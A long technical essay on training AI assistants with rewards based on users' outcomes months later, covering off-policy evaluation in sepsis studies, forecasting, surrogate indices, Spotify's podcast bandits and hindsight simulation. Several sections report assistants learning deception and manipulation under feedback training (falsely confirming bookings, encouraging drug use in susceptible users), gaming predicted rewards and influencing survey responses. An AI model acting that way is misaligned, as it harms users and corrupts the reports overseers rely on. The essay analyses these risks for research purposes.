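They had a medical reason for choosing such a late reward. In a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues cite trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but worsened survival. A program rewarded for good readings could learn to produce them in patients who then die. Patients care about survival, and recorded deaths can't be influenced by flattery.

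It was hard to work out whether the program's treatment would have been better than the doctors', because the records show what happened under the doctors' decisions, and the program would often have decided differently. The standard remedy is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors chose what the program recommends. For each decision, it divides the probability that the program would choose the treatment the patient received by the probability that the doctors would. It then multiplies these ratios over the patient's whole stay to get the patient's weight. If the program recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, a single disagreement makes the weight zero, and the patient drops out of the calculation.

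In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured how much usable data this leaves. They trained a sepsis program similar to the AI Clinician and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the recommended treatment throughout. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the full treatment of only 167 patients. These numbers are the effective sample sizes, the number of patients who actually contribute to each estimate.

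The 25 patients left after this selection were also unusual. Their stays covered an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for the average patient, because shorter histories offer fewer chances to disagree with the policy. The method could therefore favour a policy merely because it matched healthier patients. In one of the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone appeared to outperform every other policy, but the patients who had received neither mostly didn't need them.

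In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that in the AI Clinician's published results, too, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They also tried to rebuild the program, and their version recommended no treatment for one patient through hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They thought the program couldn't learn how the drugs affect blood pressure because its reward was based only on survival at 90 days.

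Komorowski and colleagues answered that the rebuilt version used a different model and far fewer patients, and that one patient proves little. Both objections are fair. They also said that the AI Clinician could not simply be favouring untreated patients, since on average it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. Their defence that they had restricted the program to treatments doctors gave fairly often is weaker. In about two thirds of its 750 medical states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. A treatment given to 5% of patients is not eccentric, but if doctors followed the program's recommendations that rarely throughout, only one patient in 400 would match two in a row. They stressed that they had tested the program only on past records and that it was nowhere near ready for use with patients.

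Later medical studies have had the same problem. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative, the effective sample size was 3 out of 2,531 patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), on drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 94 out of 44,894 for one version of its analysis, about a fiftieth of the minimum it cites for a reliable estimate.

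An assistant company knows the probability with which its model wrote each reply, and it can assign versions at random. Unlike these researchers, it need not worry that sicker patients got different treatment for reasons missing from the records. But when it uses 90-day scores from an old model to train a new one, it also finds that fewer histories match the new model as they get longer, and its histories are longer than the researchers'. Suppose each reply in the old data has a 99% chance of being one that the new model would also have given. Over 200 replies, 13% of users would have histories that match throughout. If the chance were 95%, only 35 users in a million would.

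Because assistants choose their words partly at random, an unlikely reply gets a small weight instead of zero. The weights still multiply, so a few users can dominate the result. The company can cap the weights or ignore the mismatch, but it will then be training partly on the old model's behavior. It can also keep the new model close to the old one so that most of the data stays relevant, but then it can make only small changes each round. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) similarly conclude that records of past treatment are more reliable for refining existing medical practice than for discovering new approaches. Their co-authors include Komorowski and two of his collaborators on the AI Clinician.

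### Questions that already have answers

Using past events removes the wait for outcomes most completely in forecasting. A developer can ask a model whether some event will happen by June, even though June has passed, as long as the model has no access to later information. The answer is already known, so the developer can reward the model immediately.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on news headlines and questions from a prediction market, a website where people bet on future events. The trained model matched or surpassed the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models, and its probabilities corresponded better to how often events happened. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), the training set contained over 110,000 resolved questions, and the reward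 was the negative Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% gives a score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Under this rule, a model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual estimate of the probability.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) went further by letting the model search the web during training, with filters to block anything published after each question's cutoff date. They trained it with GRPO on about 2,100 resolved questions. The trained model made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8, and its calibration improved by 30 to 40%. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the running cost. With so few questions, that difference could easily be chance,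 but matching a much more expensive model is still a good result.

These projects succeed with outcomes that originally took weeks or months to arrive, but they are not a good precedent for advice because they avoid both of its main difficulties. Each forecast receives its own score, so there is no credit to spread over 200 replies. The forecast also has practically no influence on the event. GRPO works here because the model can give forecasts of 30%, 60% and 90% for the same election, and the recorded result can be used to reward all three correctly.

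An assistant's advice affects the outcome that is later measured. If a user was told to join a swimming club and reached her goal, nobody can tell from her records what would have happened if the assistant had suggested private lessons. A company with old conversations and their 90-day scores can train a model to forecast those scores, but it can't observe the scores that different advice would have produced. *FutureWorld* extends forecast training to a live stream of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The developer has to wait for the answers, but can store any number of forecasts about an event and score them all when it occurs. Alternative plans for the same user can't all be scored this way, because she can follow only one.

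### What the reward may teach

Suppose a company has enough users to train its assistant on what they report months later. Training makes replies more likely if the users who received them tend to report better outcomes, whether or not their lives actually improved.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model trains on feedback from users it can influence. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and had language models play the users. In each iteration, the simulated users rated their conversations with the assistant, and training made the assistant behave more as it had in the best-rated conversations and less as it had in the worst-rated ones. The four settings were conversations about personal problems, travel or restaurant bookings, advice on a risky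 action, and politics.

The assistant reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. When the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see, it claimed that the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, it encouraged drug use among users who responded well to encouragement. When only 2% of users were open to such influence, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the others. It often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training reduced the harm only a little. Using another language model to remove bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

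All these ratings came during the conversation, and Williams and colleagues name short-sighted feedback as one of the causes. This supports a reasonable argument for late rewards. Users have had time to find out whether the assistant told them the truth, so later ratings should generally be harder to inflate with false claims. For example, a user who is told that a restaurant is booked when it isn't may give a thumbs-up at first, but should give a low score after arriving to find no booking. *RLHS* also supports late rewards, since training on later ratings in its simulated shop left far fewer customers with regrets.

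But a delay helps only if the user learns the truth during it. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, users in the setting about risky actions acted on the advice before giving their later feedback. In one example, the assistant suggested that a transplant patient might skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The patient did so and came back feeling free and happy, and the assistant congratulated them. A report after 90 days would reveal some such harms, but not those that take years to appear or those the user never connects with the advice.

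The assistant also has 90 days to influence the person who will report the outcome. In the goal example, it could persuade a struggling swimmer in week 11 that two lengths had always been a sensible target, and she might then report 100 instead of 40. This may be good advice, but the 90-day score can't be used to distinguish a wise revision of a goal from a convenient one unless the company records the goal on the first day and asks about that original goal.

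Training can also reward the assistant for influencing who answers the survey. If the company leaves non-respondents out of training, they contribute 0 to the update, the same as users who score the average of 50. A user heading for a score of 20 would contribute −30 by answering, so training favours replies that make unsuccessful users ignore the survey. If the company instead counts a missing answer as a score of 0, training favours anything that gets people to answer, including nagging. Estimating the missing scores from similar users who responded is better than either, but where an estimate is wrong, training can still reward the assistant for influencing whether the user answers.

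Noise makes these problems worse, because training picks up large effects before small ones. Suppose one manipulative habit leads 2% of users to report outcomes 25 points higher than they otherwise would, and the model can recognise those users from what they write. That is an effect of one standard deviation (SD), so by the formula above, detecting it takes about 6,300 such users, even when the habit varies independently across 200 replies. This requires 314,000 users in total, while detecting a genuine improvement of 0.05 SD for everybody requires 2.5 million. The size of the manipulative effect is a guess, and manipulation may be much weaker over three months. But honest improvements are probably small, so a company should expect training to pick up any strong shortcut first.

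Objective records, such as a bank balance or a timed swim, are harder for an assistant to inflate through persuasion than a survey answer, but they can still improve in ways that hurt the user. For example, an assistant rewarded when users pay off their credit cards could recommend borrowing the money from a relative, and the data would not include that new debt.

### Rewards that change later

A company can give each conversation a provisional reward at once and revise it as more information comes in. Suppose the baseline score is 50 and a user's 90-day score is first estimated at 60. The training software applies a reward of +10. After a month she mentions that she has stopped swimming, the estimate falls to 40, and the software applies a correction of −20. At 90 days she reports a score of 25, and the software applies another correction of −15. The total is −25, the same as if it had waited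 for the final score.

Training can continue at full speed while the late outcomes are pending, and the company can still penalise deception it discovers months afterwards. However, these corrections are weaker because they arrive after the model has changed. Making an old reply less likely does little good if the current model gives a different reply with the same fault. In practice, much of the training would still follow the provisional estimates, and the model would learn their errors before the late scores could correct them.

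Repeatedly revising rewards to reflect results three months later may also produce a model that plans for those results. Much of the worry about advanced AI involves systems with goals that extend far into the future, because gaining influence or avoiding correction usually helps a system only later. A model that aims no further than the end of its current reply would gain little from either. Users value an assistant that thinks ahead, so a developer might lengthen the model's planning horizon for commercial reasons without treating it as a safety decision.

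A late reward doesn't guarantee such aims. A model can earn high 90-day scores by giving sound advice in each conversation, without representing the next three months. The calculation for 200 replies also suggests that independent variation would rarely produce a coordinated plan lasting several months, and noise would probably hide the benefit of any plan it did produce. This is less reassuring for a model that can already plan and remembers earlier conversations, because it might try whole strategies instead of arriving at them by chance, one reply at a time. Such a strategy would vary between users but stay consistent throughout each user's three months, and a late reward detects the effects of consistent treatments most easily.

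## Predicting the late outcome early enough to train on it

In the mixed case described earlier, a predictor trained on past users' 90-day scores supplies the reward. The company can also use the predictions to choose between versions of the assistant. A prediction based on the conversation alone is ready in seconds. Adding data from the user's first two weeks takes longer but gives the predictor more information.

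### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of the late outcome, as when doctors track cholesterol instead of waiting to see who develops heart disease. One measurement seldom captures enough, so Athey and colleagues, a group of economists, proposed combining several into a surrogate index. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, call this the modern standard for estimating long-term effects from short experiments. In the example of the assistant for personal goals, the company would proceed as follows:

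1. It takes last year's users, whose 90-day scores it already has. For each of them it also knows on how many days of the first fortnight they worked on their goal, and how much progress they reported on day 14.
2. It fits a formula that predicts the 90-day score from these early measurements. Suppose the formula is 36 + days worked + 0.5 × progress on day 14.
3. It assigns new users at random to the older or the newer version and takes the same measurements after 14 days.
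4. It applies the formula to every new user and compares the two average predictions.

Suppose users of the older version work on their goal on an average of 4 days and report an average of 20 points of progress, which gives a prediction of 50. Users of the newer version average 4.5 days and 21.5 points, which gives 51.25. The company can then estimate a gain of 1.25 points 76 days sooner than it could with a survey on day 90.

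Using the index also takes fewer people, because it leaves out everything that happens after day 14. If the early measurements explain a quarter of the variance in 90-day scores, the index has a standard deviation of 12.5 points instead of 25. The same gain is then 0.1 SD instead of 0.05, so each version needs 1,570 answers instead of 6,280. But this only makes the estimate of the *predicted* gain more precise. If the formula is wrong for the new version, a larger sample narrows the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

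*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for the method to work. The first is that the version a user gets must be unrelated to how they would have done anyway, which random assignment ensures. The other two are harder to meet. Surrogacy means that once the company knows a user's early measurements and background, also knowing which version they used would not improve its prediction of their 90-day score. Comparability means that the early measurements predict the late score in the new experiment just as they did in last year's data.

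### How each assumption can fail

Surrogacy requires the early measurements to capture the whole effect on the late outcome. Suppose the newer version works no better than the older one in the first fortnight but is much better at getting people back to the pool in week six, when many swimmers lose interest. The measurements on day 14 are the same for both versions, so the index shows no gain. The index can also overstate the gain if users are excited by a new feature at first and then tire of it.

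Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, identify a related problem that applies to almost any assistant. Economists have used surrogates to study job-training programmes, which end before the long wait begins, but people keep using an assistant during the wait. In the example, the standard index estimates what would happen if people had the newer version for 14 days and the older one for the remaining 76, while the company wants to know what would happen if they had the newer version for all 90.

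They estimate how one period's measurements lead to the next period's while the treatment continues, then apply that step repeatedly to project further ahead. They tested this on two experiments at WeChat, a Chinese social network, each with over a million users. Both experiments had run long enough to reveal the true later effects. On average, their method reduced the bias by 59.8% compared with two simple forecasting methods. This is a substantial improvement, but about 40% of the bias remained, even with so many users and outcomes that the software records automatically.

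Surrogacy can also fail when something unmeasured affects both the early measurements and the late score. People with plenty of free time probably work on their goals more often in the first fortnight and also get further by day 90. In last year's data, each extra day of work goes with one more point, but perhaps only 0.4 of that point comes from the work and the rest from having time. If a new version nags people into two extra days of work, the index rises by 2 points but the true score rises by only 0.8, because nagging doesn't give anyone more free time.

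*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can happen even when a change affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. Two people might each work on six days, one because she had time and the other because the assistant kept reminding him. Their early measurements match, but she will probably do better. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early measurements but harms the late outcome. The reminders would do this if they made enough people give up in the second month.

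Comparability can fail even if the assistant doesn't change. Suppose most of last year's users wanted to get fit, while many of this year's want to pay off debts. Someone who reports 20% progress on a debt after two weeks may have used up their savings, and may then progress much more slowly than someone who reports the same progress on a fitness goal. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which applies the index to price discounts, describes comparability as a very strong assumption that often doesn't hold exactly.

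Hartog and colleagues looked for such failures in 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery company. If both assumptions held and the relationships were linear, the effects of a change should develop over time the way ordinary levels of activity do, but they did not (p = 0.000023). Experiments with similar early effects also tended to follow a pattern of their own, which differed significantly from that of the other experiments in about 77% of roughly 1,000 tests. Chance alone would produce a significant difference in about 5%.

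They instead treat whole experiments as the data. To predict a new change's effect on day 55, they find past experiments with similar effects over the first 20 days and look at the effects those had by day 55. This avoids assuming that differences between people predict the effects of a change, the assumption that failed in the nagging example. But it requires many finished experiments. If each of 196 comparisons enrolled 20,940 people, as calculated earlier for an effect of 0.05 SD, an assistant company would need 4.1 million participants, unless the same people could take part in several comparisons.

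### Spotify's first ten days

Spotify had a version of this problem with new podcasts. The recommender that Maystre and colleagues built relied on data from listeners who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier. A show less than 60 days old had no such listeners, so the recommender gave every new show the same default value, whether or not people were coming back to it.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) predicts the number of days on which a listener will play a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it, counting the day of discovery. The prediction uses the part of the 60 days that has already passed. The title refers to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must repeatedly choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the machines are podcasts, and the reward is the number of days played. The sample of 8.77 million discoveries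 contained 26 million such days, an average of about three per discovery.

Data for these days arrives one day at a time, which Zhang and colleagues call progressive feedback. If many people return to a new show on days two, three and four, it will probably have a good 60-day average too. The researchers used 200 older shows to estimate how listening usually declines, how much shows differ, how a show's early days relate to its later ones, and how much individual listeners vary. A Bayesian filter starts with an estimate based on this history and updates it each time more listening data arrives for the new show.

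The real filter tracks all 60 days at once, but a simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that the averages of different shows vary around 3 days, with a standard deviation of 1. In the first ten days after discovery, listeners play a typical show on 1.6 days, and shows differ from this by a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between a show's ten-day and 60-day averages is 0.8. Individual listeners vary by a standard deviation of 1.2 days in the first ten. If n listeners have finished their first ten days, the update is

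new estimate = 3 + gain × (ten-day average − 1.6)

gain = (0.8 × 1 × 0.3) / (0.3² + 1.2²/n)

If a new show's ten-day average is 1.9, the estimate depends on how many listeners produced it:

| Listeners with ten days of data | Estimated 60-day average | Remaining uncertainty (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 3.69 | 0.67 |
| A very large number | 3.80 | 0.60 |

The filter treats most of the good result as luck when there are four listeners, and gives the result much more weight when there are 100. But without data from later days, even millions of listeners can't reduce the uncertainty below 0.60, because some shows start well and fade while others build slowly.

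### Why the uncertainty is worth keeping

Suppose Spotify also has an established show with a 60-day average of 4.0, known to within 0.1. The new show's estimate after 100 listeners is 3.69, with an uncertainty of 0.67, so there is nearly a one-in-three chance that the new show is better. But a system that always picked the higher estimate would never recommend the new show, and so would learn nothing about it beyond what its first 100 listeners go on to do.

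Thompson sampling uses that chance. For each user, the software draws a random value for every show from the range that show's data allow, and recommends the show with the highest draw. In the example, it recommends the new show to about 32% of users. As more data arrive, that share rises towards 100% or falls towards zero. The randomness helps when feedback is slow, according to an earlier paper also called *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023). Without it, every user would get the same recommendation until new data changed the estimates, so a bad guess could go to everyone for weeks.

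The uncertainty also shows how much the early data are worth. Zhang and colleagues define the value of progressive feedback as the information that early results add about a show's true average, beyond what complete results already provide. Before any complete results exist, in the simplified example, it is

½ × ln(variance without early data / variance with early data)

With 100 listeners, this value is ½ × ln(1 / 0.67²), or about 0.40. Regret here means the listening lost by not always recommending the best show, and using the early data multiplies the proven upper limit on regret by e^−0.40, or 0.67. If the first ten days didn't help predict the rest, the value would be zero and the system would do no better than one that waited.

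A company can estimate this value from old data before it builds anything. For an assistant, the relevant correlation is between a *version's* early and late effects, which could be much weaker than the correlation between individual users' early and late scores. If the correlation between effects were 0.8, as in the podcast example, perfect early data would remove 40% of the uncertainty about a version's late effect. At 0.5, it would remove only 13%.

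In simulations with 200 real shows, the impatient bandit did only slightly worse than a hypothetical system that saw all 60 days immediately. A system that judged shows by whether listeners came back the next day kept making serious mistakes throughout. A system that waited for complete results did about as badly until day 60. When the researchers replaced the knowledge from older shows with an uninformative starting point, most of the advantage disappeared, so the method depends heavily on having a history of similar cases.

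### The live test

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users, on a row of up to 20 podcast suggestions on the app's home page. The control group had Maystre and colleagues' system, with its 60-day wait, and the treatment group had the same system with the filter added. Both groups saw almost the same number of recommendations, so they differed in which shows they saw.

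| Result per recommendation shown | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

For new shows, listening days rose more than discoveries did, so each discovery led to about 15% more days of listening. The filter moved recommendations away from shows that people soon dropped and towards those they kept playing. Spotify ran further tests and then adopted the method for all its users.

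The predictions guided the recommendations, but Zhang and colleagues judged the system by what listeners actually did over the 60 days. However, they counted only listening that began with a click on one of the recommendations, so some of the gain could again be time taken from other podcasts. The live system also ranked shows by its best estimate for each show, without Thompson sampling. The test is therefore strong evidence for using early data, but the evidence for deliberate exploration comes from the simulations.

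A company that makes AI assistants should not expect gains this large. For podcasts, the early measurement is part of the late outcome, because each day of listening in the first ten counts towards the 60-day total. For someone learning to swim, the early measurement, six days of working on the goal, is not part of the late outcome, being able to swim. Spotify's software also chooses from existing shows, which don't change in response to the filter, whereas training an assistant changes what the predictor has to judge.

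### Simulating the consequences

*RLHS* avoids the wait by having a language model simulate the consequences before anyone rates the advice. Liang and colleagues built three tasks: the online shop described earlier, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing a course. In each, a simulated user has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and is offered three options whose features only the assistant can see. The user talks to the assistant and then picks one option or none.

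The simulated user compares pairs of such conversations, either immediately or, in the hindsight version, after learning whether the chosen option meets the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for each task and used them with both PPO, which trains a reward model first, and DPO, which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

The benefit to the user was measured separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $950 when a suitable item was available for $770 scored 0.81.

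A small Llama model trained with PPO on immediate feedback in the shop task had an almost perfect average rating, 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But its customers' average benefit was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they needed. Training with hindsight instead raised the average benefit to 0.18. DPO gave similar results, −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with hindsight, and the same pattern appeared in the restaurant and course tasks.

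In the study with 200 people, the average benefit was −0.16 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 for the one trained with hindsight. People's first ratings of the hindsight version also correlated with how much they benefited. The other version's ratings showed no significant correlation, so a high rating wasn't evidence of a good purchase. The participants chose from scripted questions and read replies written in advance, and most finished within about five minutes. The study is good evidence that training with hindsight removes a reason to mislead people in a task of this kind. It can't show whether a simulated future matches what actually happens three months later.

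### How good the simulator has to be

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can contain errors without encouraging deception. The model that simulates the outcome doesn't have to see the conversation, so nothing the assistant tells the customer can change whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution, and the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. When they used the small assistant model as its own simulator instead of a model ten times larger, the average benefit with PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

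This answers part of the objection that a simulated outcome is only as good as the simulator. The assistant can't change the simulator's result by arguing for a better one, but it can still steer people towards choices whose results the simulator overestimates. Suppose a simulator has learned from published success stories that people who leave their jobs to start a business usually do well. An assistant trained on its outcomes would learn to recommend resigning, and the evaluator would see consistently good outcomes. Users would then follow bad advice even though nobody had lied about the outcome.

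In the shop, the simulator has little chance to make such mistakes because the answer is in the list of features. Liang and colleagues found that their language model chose the same shop as the majority of people in all ten scenarios they checked, and made the same purchase decision 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. Predicting whether someone will still be swimming in April is much harder, and a company can't check those predictions until then.

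Their proof has a similar limit. It shows that an evaluator who sees further into the future makes judgements closer to those of one who sees all of it. This bounds the error from stopping the simulation early, but not the error from simulating the future incorrectly.

Simulated hindsight can also miss bad advice if it leaves out the alternatives. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight says that only the $950 model has them, although a $770 model does too. The customer buys the $950 model, finds that it meets the requirement and has no reason to complain. Seeing how a purchase turned out doesn't reveal a better option the customer never heard about, and in real life people often don't learn about the alternatives either.

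More recent work has focused on making simulated users more realistic. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a simulator to write replies that a judge model can't tell from a real person's. A footnote reports that the simulator exploited a weakness in this reward in early experiments, so simulators can have the same fault as the assistants they help train. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulated user score its own satisfaction after each turn. Assistants trained on these scores did better than those trained on an outside judge's scores, and the training took much less computing power. But another language model judged this by checking each reply against a list of requirements. Realistic chat replies are not evidence that a simulated user's future resembles a real user's, and neither approach tests whether it does.

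### Training against a prediction

Besides removing the delay, a good predictor would keep an illness in week nine from affecting the reward, because the prediction comes before it. The company could also compare predictions before and after each reply. If a user's predicted score rises from 50 to 52 when she agrees to book swimming lessons, the reply that persuaded her gets a reward of +2, instead of sharing +30 with 199 other replies. The predictor still has to learn the value of booking lessons from noisy 90-day scores, but it may have data from thousands of users who booked them, whatever words led them to do so.

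Users benefit only where the prediction is right, and the changes that look best will tend to help less than predicted even if the assistant doesn't exploit the predictor's errors. Suppose the true effects of possible changes and the predictor's errors both average zero, with standard deviations of 0.5 points and 1 point respectively. A change with a predicted gain of 1.25 points will then bring a true gain of only 0.25 points on average, because the changes with the highest predicted gains are mostly those the predictor overestimated.

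Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards behavior that exploits such errors. In the formula above, each day of work on the goal adds one point. An assistant trained on it might learn to ask people every morning to open their training plan for two minutes, which the app records as a day of work. If the average rises from 4 days to 14, the predicted score rises by 10 points, eight times the real improvement the company hoped for, even though nobody swims any better. This could happen even if the formula fitted last year's data perfectly, because nobody last year used an assistant that behaved this way.

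The remaining uncertainty can help here too, but the company should use it in the opposite way from Spotify. Suppose one kind of reply has a predicted score of 55, give or take 2, and another has 60, give or take 10. Thompson sampling would often try the second, which makes sense if somebody will measure the result and correct the estimate. If the model will take thousands of training steps before any late outcome arrives, it is safer to reward the prediction minus its uncertainty, which gives 53 for the first and 50 for the second. This protects users only if the estimated uncertainty is large wherever the prediction is likely to be wrong. A predictor can give a new kind of reply a very small uncertainty simply because the reply resembles an old one in the features the predictor uses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their method, which assumes that the knowledge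 taken from older shows is correct.

The company can also correct the predictor as real scores arrive. Ninety days after the two-minute sessions begin, the company will see that extra days of work no longer go with better results, and a new formula will give those days less weight. By then the assistant may have spent three months learning to produce them. Training no longer waits for the late scores, but the delay still limits how quickly the company can find and fix the predictor's mistakes. In the meantime, keeping the model close to the version whose users supplied the data again limits the damage. The company also has to keep some of the late scores out of the fitting so that it can test the predictor on them.

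## Testing a reward model against late outcomes

A company can validate its reward model against users' 90-day results in two ways. It can compare users, to see whether those whose conversations scored higher got further towards their goals, or compare versions of the assistant, to see whether a change that raised scores also helped users get further. The company mainly needs the second comparison, because training is a change that raises scores. Comparing users is much easier, but the result can be misleading however much data the company collects.

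### Motivated users

Suppose half of the users in the goal example are highly motivated. They describe their plans in detail, so the assistant gives them specific replies, which the reward model scores higher. They also tend to reach their goals, mostly because they are motivated. The company trains a newer version of the assistant to write long, specific plans for everyone. This raises every score by one point, but the long plans discourage some of the less motivated users.

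| | Older version: reward score | Older version: attainment | Newer version: reward score | Newer version: attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated users | 2 | 60 | 3 | 60 |
| Other users | 1 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| All users | 1.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 49 |

Among users of the older version, the correlation between score and attainment is 0.4, and one extra point of reward goes with 20 extra points of attainment. Average attainment falls by one point with the newer version, but the company would expect a 20-point rise if it attributed the pattern among older-version users to better replies. Adjusting for motivation would help only to the extent that the company can measure it.

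*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from a website. People who click more may also buy more, but a change that makes links more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

### Extra heartbeats

A trial of heart drugs shows how much harm this mistake can do. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death that doctors often treated with drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out a plausible mechanism. The heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled, and the extra beats can turn into fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. The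 trial's hypothesis, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), was therefore that suppressing the extra beats would save lives.

The researchers first found patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. They then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, so everyone who received a drug had already responded well on the surrogate. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drug group had about 37 more deaths than it would have had at the placebo rate.

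Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress did have a 41% lower rate of fatal rhythm disturbances and cardiac arrests than patients whose extra beats were hard to suppress (34% lower after adjusting for other differences in health). But easy suppression was apparently a sign of a healthier heart, and the drugs did harm in some other way that the researchers could not identify. More early measurements might not have revealed the harm, because non-fatal problems such as fainting were equally common with and without the drugs.

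The trial detected the harm with about 1,500 patients because the effect was large. The difference in deaths corresponds to about 0.2 SD, four times the effect in the goal example. If the harm had been 0.05 SD, as in that example, a trial of this size would have had only about a 16% chance of a significant result.

### How many answers, and how many versions

To detect a correlation of r across people, with the same thresholds as before, the company needs about

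N = (1.96 + 0.84)² / r²

answers. For r = 0.05 this comes to 3,140, or about 5,230 people if 60% respond. A correlation of 0.05 means that users whose scores are one standard deviation higher report 1.25 more points of attainment on average. The company can get all these answers from a single version, in a single 90-day wait.

A correlation across versions has only one data point per version, no matter how many people use each one. The table shows the smallest correlation that counts as significant, and roughly how strong the true correlation must be for an 80% chance of detecting it.

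| Versions | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Testing ten versions at one per quarter takes two and a half years. The company could test all ten at once with about 105,000 users, but it would have to build ten versions that differ enough to be worth comparing.

These figures assume that the company knows each version's average outcome exactly. In practice, chance differences between the groups of users blur the averages and weaken the correlation. Reliability is the share of the observed variation between versions that reflects real differences. If the reward scores are precise, then

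observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose the true averages of the ten versions vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 6,280 answers per version, reliability is 0.72, and a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.68, just above the 0.63 needed for significance. With 1,000 answers per version, reliability is 0.29, and the same correlation shrinks to 0.43, too low to be significant.

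Outcomes can be far less reliable than this, even at companies with millions of users. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) analysed 262 experiments on a consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each group. The outcome was profit up to four weeks after each experiment ended. Its reliability was about 0.10, and the margin of error included zero. At that reliability, even a fast measurement that tracked the true effects perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.32 with measured profit, and detecting that correlation would take more than 70 experiments. Goal attainment is probably less noisy than profit, but small differences between versions would also lower its reliability.

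### Accidents that raise both averages

Noise can also create a false correlation between reward scores and outcomes. Suppose one version's group happens to include more motivated users. That version's average reward score and average attainment both rise, even if it is no better than the others. Another version gets fewer motivated users, and both of its averages fall. Across the versions, higher scores then appear to bring better outcomes. This is correlated measurement error, and it arises because the company measures both averages on the same people.

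A simplified formula gives its size. If real differences between versions make up the same share R of the observed variation in both averages, then

observed correlation = R × true correlation across versions + (1 − R) × correlation across people

Suppose versions with higher scores truly have worse outcomes, with a correlation of −0.4, while the correlation across people is +0.4. If R is 0.25, the company will on average observe −0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2, so a harmful reward model will look mildly useful. Adding more versions of the same size reduces the uncertainty around +0.2 but doesn't bring the estimate closer to −0.4.

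Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues collected advice on this problem from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their paper, *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), describes a placebo test for it. The company shuffles the labels that record which user had which version, then calculates the correlation again. The shuffled groups can't differ because of the version, so any pattern that remains comes from noise. In the goal example, the correlation between the shuffled groups would be about 0.4, the same as across people. So when experiments are small, a comparison across versions mostly repeats the comparison across people.

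### Removing the shared noise

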